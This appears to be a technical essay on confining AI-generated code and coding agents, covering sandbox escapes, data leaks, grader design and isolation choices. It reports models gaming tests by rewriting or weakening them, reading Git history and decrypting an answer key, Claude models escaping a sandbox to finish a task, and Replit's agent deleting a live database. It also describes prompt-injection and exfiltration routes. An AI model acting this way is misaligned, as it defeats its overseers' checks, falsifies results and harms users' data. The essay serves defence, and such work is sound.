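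In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported another gap (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data*). Its researchers exploited the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact a machine the attacker controls, and so pass on information from the sandbox. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told his team it didn't yet know how to fix it. As of 13 October there was no fix. AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

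This account comes mainly from AIR, and Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman believed the flaw was old. If so, it was probably already there in August, when Vercel invited researchers to defeat both the microVM and the firewall in a two-week challenge worth up to $1 million (ITPro, *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*).

A job that doesn't need the network should have no access to it, so that there is no approved server to use as a relay. The block has to include DNS, which translates names such as `example.com` into numerical addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Vercel's `deny-all` setting also blocks DNS, but the default setting allows everything. Tuttle mentions other gaps in supposedly closed sandboxes, such as an empty allowlist that permits all traffic because the software treats it as no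 rule.

Many jobs need the network only at the start. In Cloudflare's example, the harness lets the sandbox reach GitHub and a package registry, installs the packages, and then blocks all web requests before the untrusted work begins. This way, the summary function can use `pandas` and still run offline. Private data shouldn't enter the sandbox until network access is blocked, because installing a package can run code that may be hostile.

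If the job needs the network throughout, each entry on its allowlist should be as narrow as possible. Docker's default list for its sandboxes includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, and Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need. For sensitive destinations, the proxy can decrypt each request and check its contents, as Anthropic's now does. This takes more work and gives the proxy access to everything the job sends.

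The operator also has to confirm that the network rules are in effect. By default, a job on GitLab's agent platform runs without a sandbox if it can't create one. The job may finish normally, and only a warning in its log shows that the network rules had no effect. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab recommends testing the sandbox with a job that tries to reach various destinations and prints the results.

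### Files that other software later runs

An agent working on a software project has to return its changes, and some of the files it changes are instructions for other programs. When a developer starts Docker Sandboxes in a project folder, the agent edits the same files that the developer sees on the host. Docker warns that some of these files run during normal work, such as a code editor's task settings, the configuration for automatic testing, and a `Makefile`, which tells a build tool what to do.

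Git hooks are particularly easy to miss. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, can run small scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before it records a change. The hooks sit in Git's own folder, and the `git diff` command, which lists what has changed in the project, doesn't show them. A developer could read and approve every line of that list, then run a hook that the agent had written. The hook runs on the host with the developer's full permissions, even though the agent's code never broke out of the microVM.

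*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), by researchers at the security company Pillar, reports seven ways past the sandboxes of the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent only wrote files its rules allowed. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension, then read the files and ran what they specified.

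The other three were failures in deciding what the agent could do directly. One sandbox used a macOS profile that allowed every operation it didn't explicitly block. One tool approved commands by name, although a command that normally only displays information can do much more with different arguments. In the last case, agents could reach a powerful background service on the host and use it to do things their own sandbox forbade. Cohen and colleagues recommend starting from a profile that denies everything, judging a command by its arguments and effects, and blocking access to such services unless the job requires them.

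By publication in July 2026, the makers had fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the reports of the other two, both in its Antigravity, as valid but gave them a lower priority because an attacker would first have to persuade a developer to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that trusting unfamiliar repositories is an everyday risk with these agents. Pillar has a reason to stress handovers between agents and trusted software, since it sells a product that monitors them, but the other makers found the problems serious enough to fix.

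Sometimes the trusted software runs a file before the user has agreed to anything. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. A stranger's repository could include a hook in those settings, and the hook would run before the user answered. Anthropic received three reports of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs the project's settings.

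One defence is Docker's clone mode, in which the agent works on a private clone and the microVM can read the original repository but can't change it. The developer then fetches the agent's changes through Git, which doesn't transfer hooks. A changed `Makefile` does transfer, but the developer can see it in the list of changes. The agent can read everything in the repository, so the network rules still matter.

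Reviewing the changes works only if somebody does it carefully, and many people probably won't, judging by how users approved Claude Code's requests. It is safer to build and test the changed project in a sandbox as well, so that a malicious build file has no access to the developer's machine. Cohen and colleagues also want tools to ask for explicit approval when an agent changes anything the host runs automatically. These requests would be much rarer than requests about every command, so users would be more likely to read them.

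An attack can also spread from one sandbox to another through shared files. Docker lets agents share a store of "skills", which are instructions and scripts for particular tasks. If code in one sandbox can write to the store, it can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later uses. Docker describes the store as read-only by default in one place and read-write in another, so users should choose the mode themselves.

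An AI agent can treat even ordinary text as instructions. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the successful prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read it. The staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The summary function's task is much easier than a coding agent's, because it only needs to return a few numbers. If the harness accepts only numbers, no later program will treat them as instructions. A returned table needs a little more care. For example, spreadsheet programs may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so the harness should keep such cells as plain text.

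### Grades and other results

The submission in UT Austin's slides that rewrites its own tests doesn't have to escape from anything either. If the teacher moves the whole grading folder into a disposable virtual machine, the login keys on the teacher's computer are safe, but the submission can still rewrite the tests because they are in the virtual machine with it. The teacher then receives a perfect score for the program, even if it does nothing useful.

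Making the test file read-only prevents that change. But the tests still import the submission, so both run in one process and share its memory. The submission can change the function that compares answers, the expected values that Python has already loaded, or the record of which tests passed. If the harness checks only the exit code, the number a process returns when it ends, the submission can end the process early with the number that means success. HumanEval's runtime guard also runs in this process, so it can't prevent deliberate interference.

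Running the tests in a second process helps only if the submission can't control that process or write to its files. A submission with administrator rights in the virtual machine where the tests run can do both.

The submission need not be malicious. A model that has to make the tests pass may find it easiest to change the tests. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test, and a model work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. In both cases, the models used information they already had access to.

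A safer design keeps the tests outside and lets only plain data cross the boundary. Suppose the summary function should return the number of rows in a CSV file and the total of its "amount" column. One hidden test is a three-row file with amounts of 10, 20 and 30, so the correct answer is 3 rows and a total of 60.

1. The harness starts a new virtual machine without a network. It contains the submission, the libraries it needs and a small program called a runner. The hidden tests, the expected answers and the project's history stay outside.
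2. The harness sends in the text of the three-row file, without the answer.
3. The runner calls the function and sends back the result as a line of JSON, a simple text format for data: `{"rows": 3, "total": 60}`. The runner shares a process with the submission, so the harness has to assume that hostile code could have written this line.
4. A supervisor outside the virtual machine enforces a time limit and a maximum length for the reply. Afterwards it destroys the virtual machine.
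5. A separate grading process, also outside, reads the reply. It accepts exactly two numbers with the expected names and treats anything else as a wrong answer. It doesn't use `pickle` or `eval` to read the reply, because either could run code that the submission had put there.
6. The grading process compares the numbers with 3 and 60 and records the mark. It never imports the submission.

A submission now gains very little by taking over the runner, because the grading process doesn't accept the word "passed" as an answer and the expected answers aren't anywhere in the virtual machine. To get the mark, the submission has to send the right numbers, and the most practical way to find them is to add up the column. The hidden file in SandboxEscapeBench works on the same principle.

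| Arrangement inside an intact virtual machine | Can the submission change the test files? | Can it read the expected answers? | Can it fake a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a writable folder, same process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests in a read-only folder, same process | No | Yes | Yes, through the shared memory |
| Inputs sent in, answers compared outside | No | No | Only by guessing the answer |

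The design doesn't improve the tests themselves. A function that always returns 3 and 60 would pass this one, so the grader needs many different files. If the same virtual machine handles all of them, the submission can store earlier inputs, which could matter if the tests are related. Using a new virtual machine for each test prevents that, and snapshots make it practical. The grader should also limit feedback, because someone who can submit repeatedly and see which tests passed can gradually work out some of the hidden answers.

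Anything else that counts towards the grade must also come from outside the submission. If the score depends on speed, the supervisor should measure the time, since the submission can change whatever the runner reports. UT Austin's supervisor produces a "receipt" for each job. In the slides' example, the receipt shows that the job used 599 seconds of processor time and that the kernel killed it after it reached its 1 GiB memory limit. The teacher can then tell the student that the program ran out of memory, not that it gave a wrong answer.

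Some projects are hard to test this way. A large program often has hundreds of tests that import its parts and examine them directly, and rewriting them all to exchange plain data would take a lot of work. A common compromise is to copy only the changed source files into a new virtual machine, add the original tests and run them there. This discards any changes the agent made to the test files, which is enough for a careless agent. But the tests and the submission still share a process, so a pass is weak evidence if the code was written to cheat. The grader can also run a smaller set of hidden tests that send input to the whole program and compare its output outside it, and reject any submission that fails them.

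## When is a contract enough, and when is a disposable virtual machine needed?

A contract is enough for generated code that nobody is using to attack the harness, but the harness usually can't identify that code in advance. Some security specialists therefore advise treating all generated code as hostile, while some developers plan for accidental errors by the model rather than deliberate harm.

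### Treating all generated code as hostile

NVIDIA's red team, which got past PandasAI's filter, holds that code from a language model is always untrusted and must run in a sandbox. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a similar view. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped develop, includes the risks of attackers redirecting an agent's goal, poisoned components, unexpected code execution, and "rogue agents" that act on their own.

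One reason for this caution is that much of the code runs without review. In the CSV harness, no person sees the function before it runs. Developers who use coding agents could review everything, but OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many turn on auto-accept, which lets the agent act with their full permissions and very little oversight. Agents also often edit files unrelated to the task, and reviewers who concentrate on the change they asked for overlook these edits, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in this kind of work. Tests written by the same agent don't help much, because agents sometimes delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes.

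A stranger can also steer the model that writes the code. OWASP's examples of text that may carry hidden instructions include bug reports, review comments, README files, release notes, web pages and error messages. Error messages are easy to overlook; for example, a harness might keep the contents of a CSV file from the model but send back any errors so that the model can correct its function. Python's error messages often include the value that caused the error, so text from a malicious cell can still reach the model.

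Packages can bring in hostile code even when the model and everything it reads are harmless. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them. The generated program then contains an ordinary import, so a check of its source finds nothing wrong. OWASP advises treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and keeping an internal list of approved packages.

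Anthropic adds a reason that involves no attacker. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often ones that nobody thought to prohibit. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. Blocklists are the most vulnerable to this because they stop only what somebody thought to list. Even if the model has no harmful aim, the harness has to withstand much the same behaviour as it would from an attacker.

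These arguments establish that hostile code could reach almost any harness, but they give little evidence of how often it does. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) cite a named incident for six of the ten risks and insist that the risks are not theoretical, but they give no rates. Their example of a rogue agent is Replit's, which deleted a customer's live database. That needed no attacker either, and an enforced ban on changing the database would probably have prevented it.

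### An honest but unreliable model

NanoResearch's *Security & sandbox* starts from the opposite assumption, that the model writing the code is "honest but unreliable". In NanoResearch, a model takes ideas from the abstracts of published papers and writes Python code, which the tool then runs. Its developers expect that the model won't try to steal data, but may open network connections, write files in the wrong place or start an endless loop.

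The protections suit that assumption. NanoResearch checks the path of every file it saves for the model and refuses any outside the workspace. The kernel caps memory at 2 GB, and a run ends after 240 seconds by default. The restriction on packages is only an instruction in the prompt, which the developers call a soft guarantee. To block network access, NanoResearch removes the proxy settings that programs use. This works where the proxy is the only way out, but on a typical home connection a program can connect directly.

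The running code can also read any file that the user can read, so the version of the CSV function that steals data would succeed. The code could presumably write outside the workspace too, because NanoResearch checks paths only when it saves a file itself. The developers disclose most of this and warn against using a machine that holds secrets the local user shouldn't see. They suggest a personal development machine or a virtual machine, but the personal machine is the weaker option because it usually contains its owner's credentials. The developers also recommend switching to a Docker container with no network before opening the tool to other people.

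Their assumption is reasonable because it is correct for the great majority of runs, especially when researchers write their own prompts and use their own data. Hugging Face reported no damage from its own use of smolagents, whose local executor makes similar compromises. The protections also add almost no overhead, so nobody has much reason to switch them off.

The assumption fails when an honest model follows somebody else's instructions. NanoResearch's developers know that a hostile abstract could contain such instructions, so they cut each abstract to about 280 characters and tell the model not to copy from it. But a harmful instruction can fit in 280 characters, and neither measure limits what the code can do once it runs. They also suggest that users doing sensitive work turn off the literature search or restrict it to a chosen list of papers, which is better because it keeps text from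 unknown sources away from the model.

Stronger isolation has drawbacks besides start-up delay. Some work is unsuited to a virtual machine. Prasakis notes that SideKernel runs Linux, so it can't test applications written for the Mac that hosts it. Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork's local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software, inside the virtual machine. Some of them needed a database or another program on the host, and updates to the virtual machine broke others, so Anthropic moved them out. The loss of visibility that Cowork's business customers complained about may also let an attack inside the guest go unnoticed for longer.

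### The cost of a run

We can compare these costs with the benefit only by using invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a company runs 100,000 generated functions a month and one of those runs is hostile. The hostile run has a 90% chance of defeating a contract and a 1% chance of defeating a virtual machine. If it defeats the confinement, the company loses $500,000.

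1. Under the contract, the expected loss is 0.90 × $500,000, or $450,000 a month.
2. In the virtual machine, it is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 a month.
3. The virtual machine therefore saves $445,000 a month. Spread over 100,000 runs, that is $4.45 a run.

The virtual machine is worth using if it adds less than $4.45 to the cost of each run. In general, it saves *h* × *L* × (*c* − *v*) per run, where *h* is the share of runs that are hostile, *L* is the loss, and *c* and *v* are the chances that a hostile run defeats the contract and the virtual machine, respectively. A second of server time costs far less than a cent, so even a full boot of a Firecracker machine is easily worth the cost.

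Now suppose only one run in 100 million is hostile. The company would expect to wait about 83 years for a hostile run. The saving falls to $0.00445 a run, or $445 a month. That still covers the server time, but it doesn't pay for many hours of an engineer's time maintaining virtual machines.

Whether somebody is waiting for the result also matters in this case. If that person's time costs $60 an hour, each second of delay costs about 1.7 cents. *Nanvix* reports that a full boot takes 1,055 milliseconds, which costs about 1.8 cents, several times what the virtual machine saves. Restoring a snapshot takes 69 milliseconds, which costs about 0.12 cents, so the virtual machine is still worthwhile.

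A contract isn't the only alternative, however. The table adds an OS sandbox, with an invented 10% chance of defeat.

| Confinement | Chance of defeat | Expected loss per run if 1 in 100,000 is hostile | Expected loss per run if 1 in 100 million is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 90% | $4.50 | 0.45 cents |
| OS sandbox | 10% | 50 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Disposable virtual machine | 1% | 5 cents | 0.005 cents |

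Compared with the OS sandbox, the virtual machine saves 45 cents a run when hostile code is common, which still justifies using it. When hostile code is rare, it saves only 0.045 cents, less than the cost of waiting for the snapshot. The OS sandbox saves 0.4 cents compared with the contract and, based on Sandlock's 5 milliseconds, costs less than 0.01 cents in waiting. With these numbers, the OS sandbox is the best choice for an impatient user who very rarely runs hostile code.

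Contracts also have ongoing drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. STELP wrongly stopped about 2% of the safe programs in its detection test, and each wrongly stopped program means a retry or a complaint.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that hostile runs happen at a steady rate, like accidents. But an attacker who gets past a contract can use the same route again and tell other people about it, so a weak contract increases the share of hostile runs. A rate of one in 100 million may describe only the period before anyone thought the harness was worth attacking.

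Repeated attempts also change the odds. Prompt injections succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but Anthropic reports 5–6% for attackers who get 100 attempts and adapt to the results. That increase isn't proof of clever adaptation, since 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1% would succeed nearly 10% of the time. Still, the single-attempt figure gives a poor idea of what a patient attacker can achieve. (These figures measure how easily an attacker can steer the model, not how easily code escapes from a sandbox.)

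The invented 1% for the virtual machine could mean that every attempt has an independent 1% chance of escaping, in which case an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of escaping at least once. It is more realistic to suppose that 1% of attackers have a working escape and will succeed nearly every time, while the rest will fail however often they try. The percentage can also rise suddenly. Once a demonstration of Januscape was public, many more people could attack hosts without the patch, so how quickly an operator installs patches may matter more than any long-run average.

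Attackers' adaptation sometimes helps the defender. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, which suggests that a new escape of this kind is worth a lot of money. An attacker who expects to gain $20,000 from a harness will probably look for an exposed key or a carelessly written network rule instead of using such an escape.

The break-even cost changed a thousandfold with the assumed share of hostile runs, so the calculation is more useful for showing how much that assumption matters than for giving an answer. A company can't measure the share in advance, but it knows whether strangers can influence the code, its data or its packages. If they can, it is safer to assume that some runs will be hostile once there is something worth taking.

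### What users and developers do now

Of the 68 coding agent users in Prasakis's survey, 26 were running their agents in a sandbox at the time, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Many of the 26 chose strong isolation. Twelve used Docker Sandboxes, which are microVMs, and nine used a full virtual machine, though some may have used both.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, 11 didn't know of a good one, and seven thought the one built into their agent was sufficient. Those seven presumably had some protection, and counting them as sandbox users would raise the total to 33 of 68, just under half. But a third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be considerably lower than his figure.

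Among the survey's 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said that the sandbox was slow. Of the seven who had given up, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reducing setup time may improve security more than reducing boot time.

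Agent developers differ as much as their users do. *Harness Engineering* compares the July 2026 source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several open-source projects. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, is at one extreme, and its safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex has the most elaborate controls in the study, with policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and an OS sandbox that works on three platforms.

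Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a common coding benchmark are nevertheless in the same range as those of programs about a thousand times its size. The developers measured these scores themselves, using different models at different times, so the comparison is loose. But if it is roughly right, confinement doesn't improve an agent's score, and developers who compete on scores have little reason to add it.

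Several agents rely partly on asking the user for approval. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The OS sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, so someone who used to see 100 would now see 16 and might read them.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic doubts that this kind of oversight will remain effective as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Its newer "auto mode" approves safer actions without asking and catches roughly 83% of cases where the agent oversteps its task. The rest still get through, so a boundary is still needed behind it.

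### A scale for comparing sandboxes

Products with very different protections are all called sandboxes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published by georgebuilds in March 2026, attempts to score them. It rates the strength of each protection from 0 to 4.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the rule | Generated code with open access to the network |
| 1 | The process can ignore the rule | NanoResearch's changes to the proxy settings |
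| 2 | Software enforces the rule | A proxy outside the process that checks destinations |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and the process can't undo it | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | The thing to attack isn't there | A sandbox with no network device |

Against hostile code, a runtime guard in ordinary Python is only a 1. Software enforces it, as with a 2, but the code can bypass it from inside the process.

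The taxonomy scores each product separately on seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. E2B gets a 4 for isolation but only a 1 for credentials, because it passes secrets to the code as environment variables. georgebuilds considers the most common arrangement to be a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it a false sense of security. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments.

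When two products work together, georgebuilds gives the pair the higher of their two scores at each layer, which is too generous if one product runs inside the other and depends on it. A network filter enforced by the guest's kernel scores a 3, but code that takes over that kernel can switch the filter off. A microVM's 4 for isolation is also generous, because the hypervisor and the host's kernel can still be attacked, as Januscape showed.

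TechRadar points out that most of the scores for the 26 products come from documentation instead of tests. Other specialists have not yet reviewed version 1.0, and it has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as stopping the agent automatically or replacing its credentials. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a product than as a ranking.

### Minimum isolation by situation

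The choice depends mainly on who can influence the code and what it could reach if the confinement failed. Anthropic's deployment guide also says that not every deployment needs maximum security. It recommends a light OS sandbox for many individual developers and automated build jobs, and says gVisor or a virtual machine is often worth the extra overhead when content is untrusted or several customers share a system. The minimums below are judgements based on how each boundary fails, and nobody has measured the thresholds.

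| Situation | Minimum isolation | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a competent person has read, used on trusted data | Time limit | Backups |
| Generated code with trusted prompts, data and packages, and nothing valuable within reach | Contract in a separate process, with kernel limits | Fixed list of packages |
| The same code on a machine that holds credentials or private files | OS sandbox | Credential folders blocked, network off |
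| A coding agent on the developer's own, familiar project | OS sandbox | Short list of network destinations; review of files that other programs run |
| Short functions that strangers can influence and that need no outside libraries | An interpreter such as Monty, inside an OS sandbox | No secrets in the process; one session per process |
| An agent that works on unfamiliar projects or chooses its own packages | Disposable virtual machine, or gVisor | Temporary credentials with few permissions |
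| Any programs submitted by the public or by several customers | Disposable microVM for each job | No shared writable storage; rapid patching |
| Tests of a model's ability to hack | Disposable microVM on a separate computer | No connection to other systems; monitoring from outside |

An analyst who summarises her own sales files with generated code should therefore use an OS sandbox, because her computer holds credentials. If her company later offers the same tool to customers, who upload their own files, strangers can influence the code and one customer's function may be able to access another's data, even if the prompts and the program stay the same. In that case, if the functions use `pandas`, each job should get its own disposable microVM.

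The row for Monty is the most debatable. Someone broke Monty completely within 48 hours, so the table adds an OS sandbox around it. With both layers, an attacker needs one flaw in the interpreter and another in the kernel or the sandbox's rules. A microVM is still the safer choice if an escape could expose many customers' data at once.

For unfamiliar projects, the table is stricter than OWASP, which accepts containers, restricted shells, virtual machines and temporary cloud workspaces without ranking them. A restricted shell, which permits only certain commands, is closer to a contract than to a kernel boundary. A container still leaves the host exposed to kernel flaws such as Copy Fail.

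Keeping the same virtual machine for months may be acceptable for one person and one project, but not when the next job belongs to somebody else or comes from a different source, because anything hostile left in the machine would carry over.

### Combining the layers

A harness can combine several of these methods. It makes sense to set them up from the outside in, so that each layer still works if everything inside it has failed.

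1. Leave out every file and credential the job doesn't need. No other layer then has to protect them.
2. Choose the outer boundary from the table. Set the limits on total time, memory and processes from outside it.
3. Put the network rules and any proxy that adds credentials outside the boundary as well. Keep the traffic logs there, which makes up for some of the visibility that security staff lose.
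4. Inside the boundary, run the code as an ordinary user in an OS sandbox. A strict filter may block the very system call that an attacker needs to take over the guest's kernel.
5. Add the contract last, for clear error messages, repeatable results, and rules about which functions the program may use.
6. Treat whatever comes back as untrusted, and don't let the host run it.

The code passes through the layers in roughly the opposite order. A pre-run check can reject a faulty program in milliseconds, before the harness starts a virtual machine for it, so the contract can save money.

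Skipping the virtual machine for programs that pass the check would be a mistake wherever strangers can influence the code. An attacker will disguise a malicious program well enough to pass, and the harness would then run it without the virtual machine's protection.
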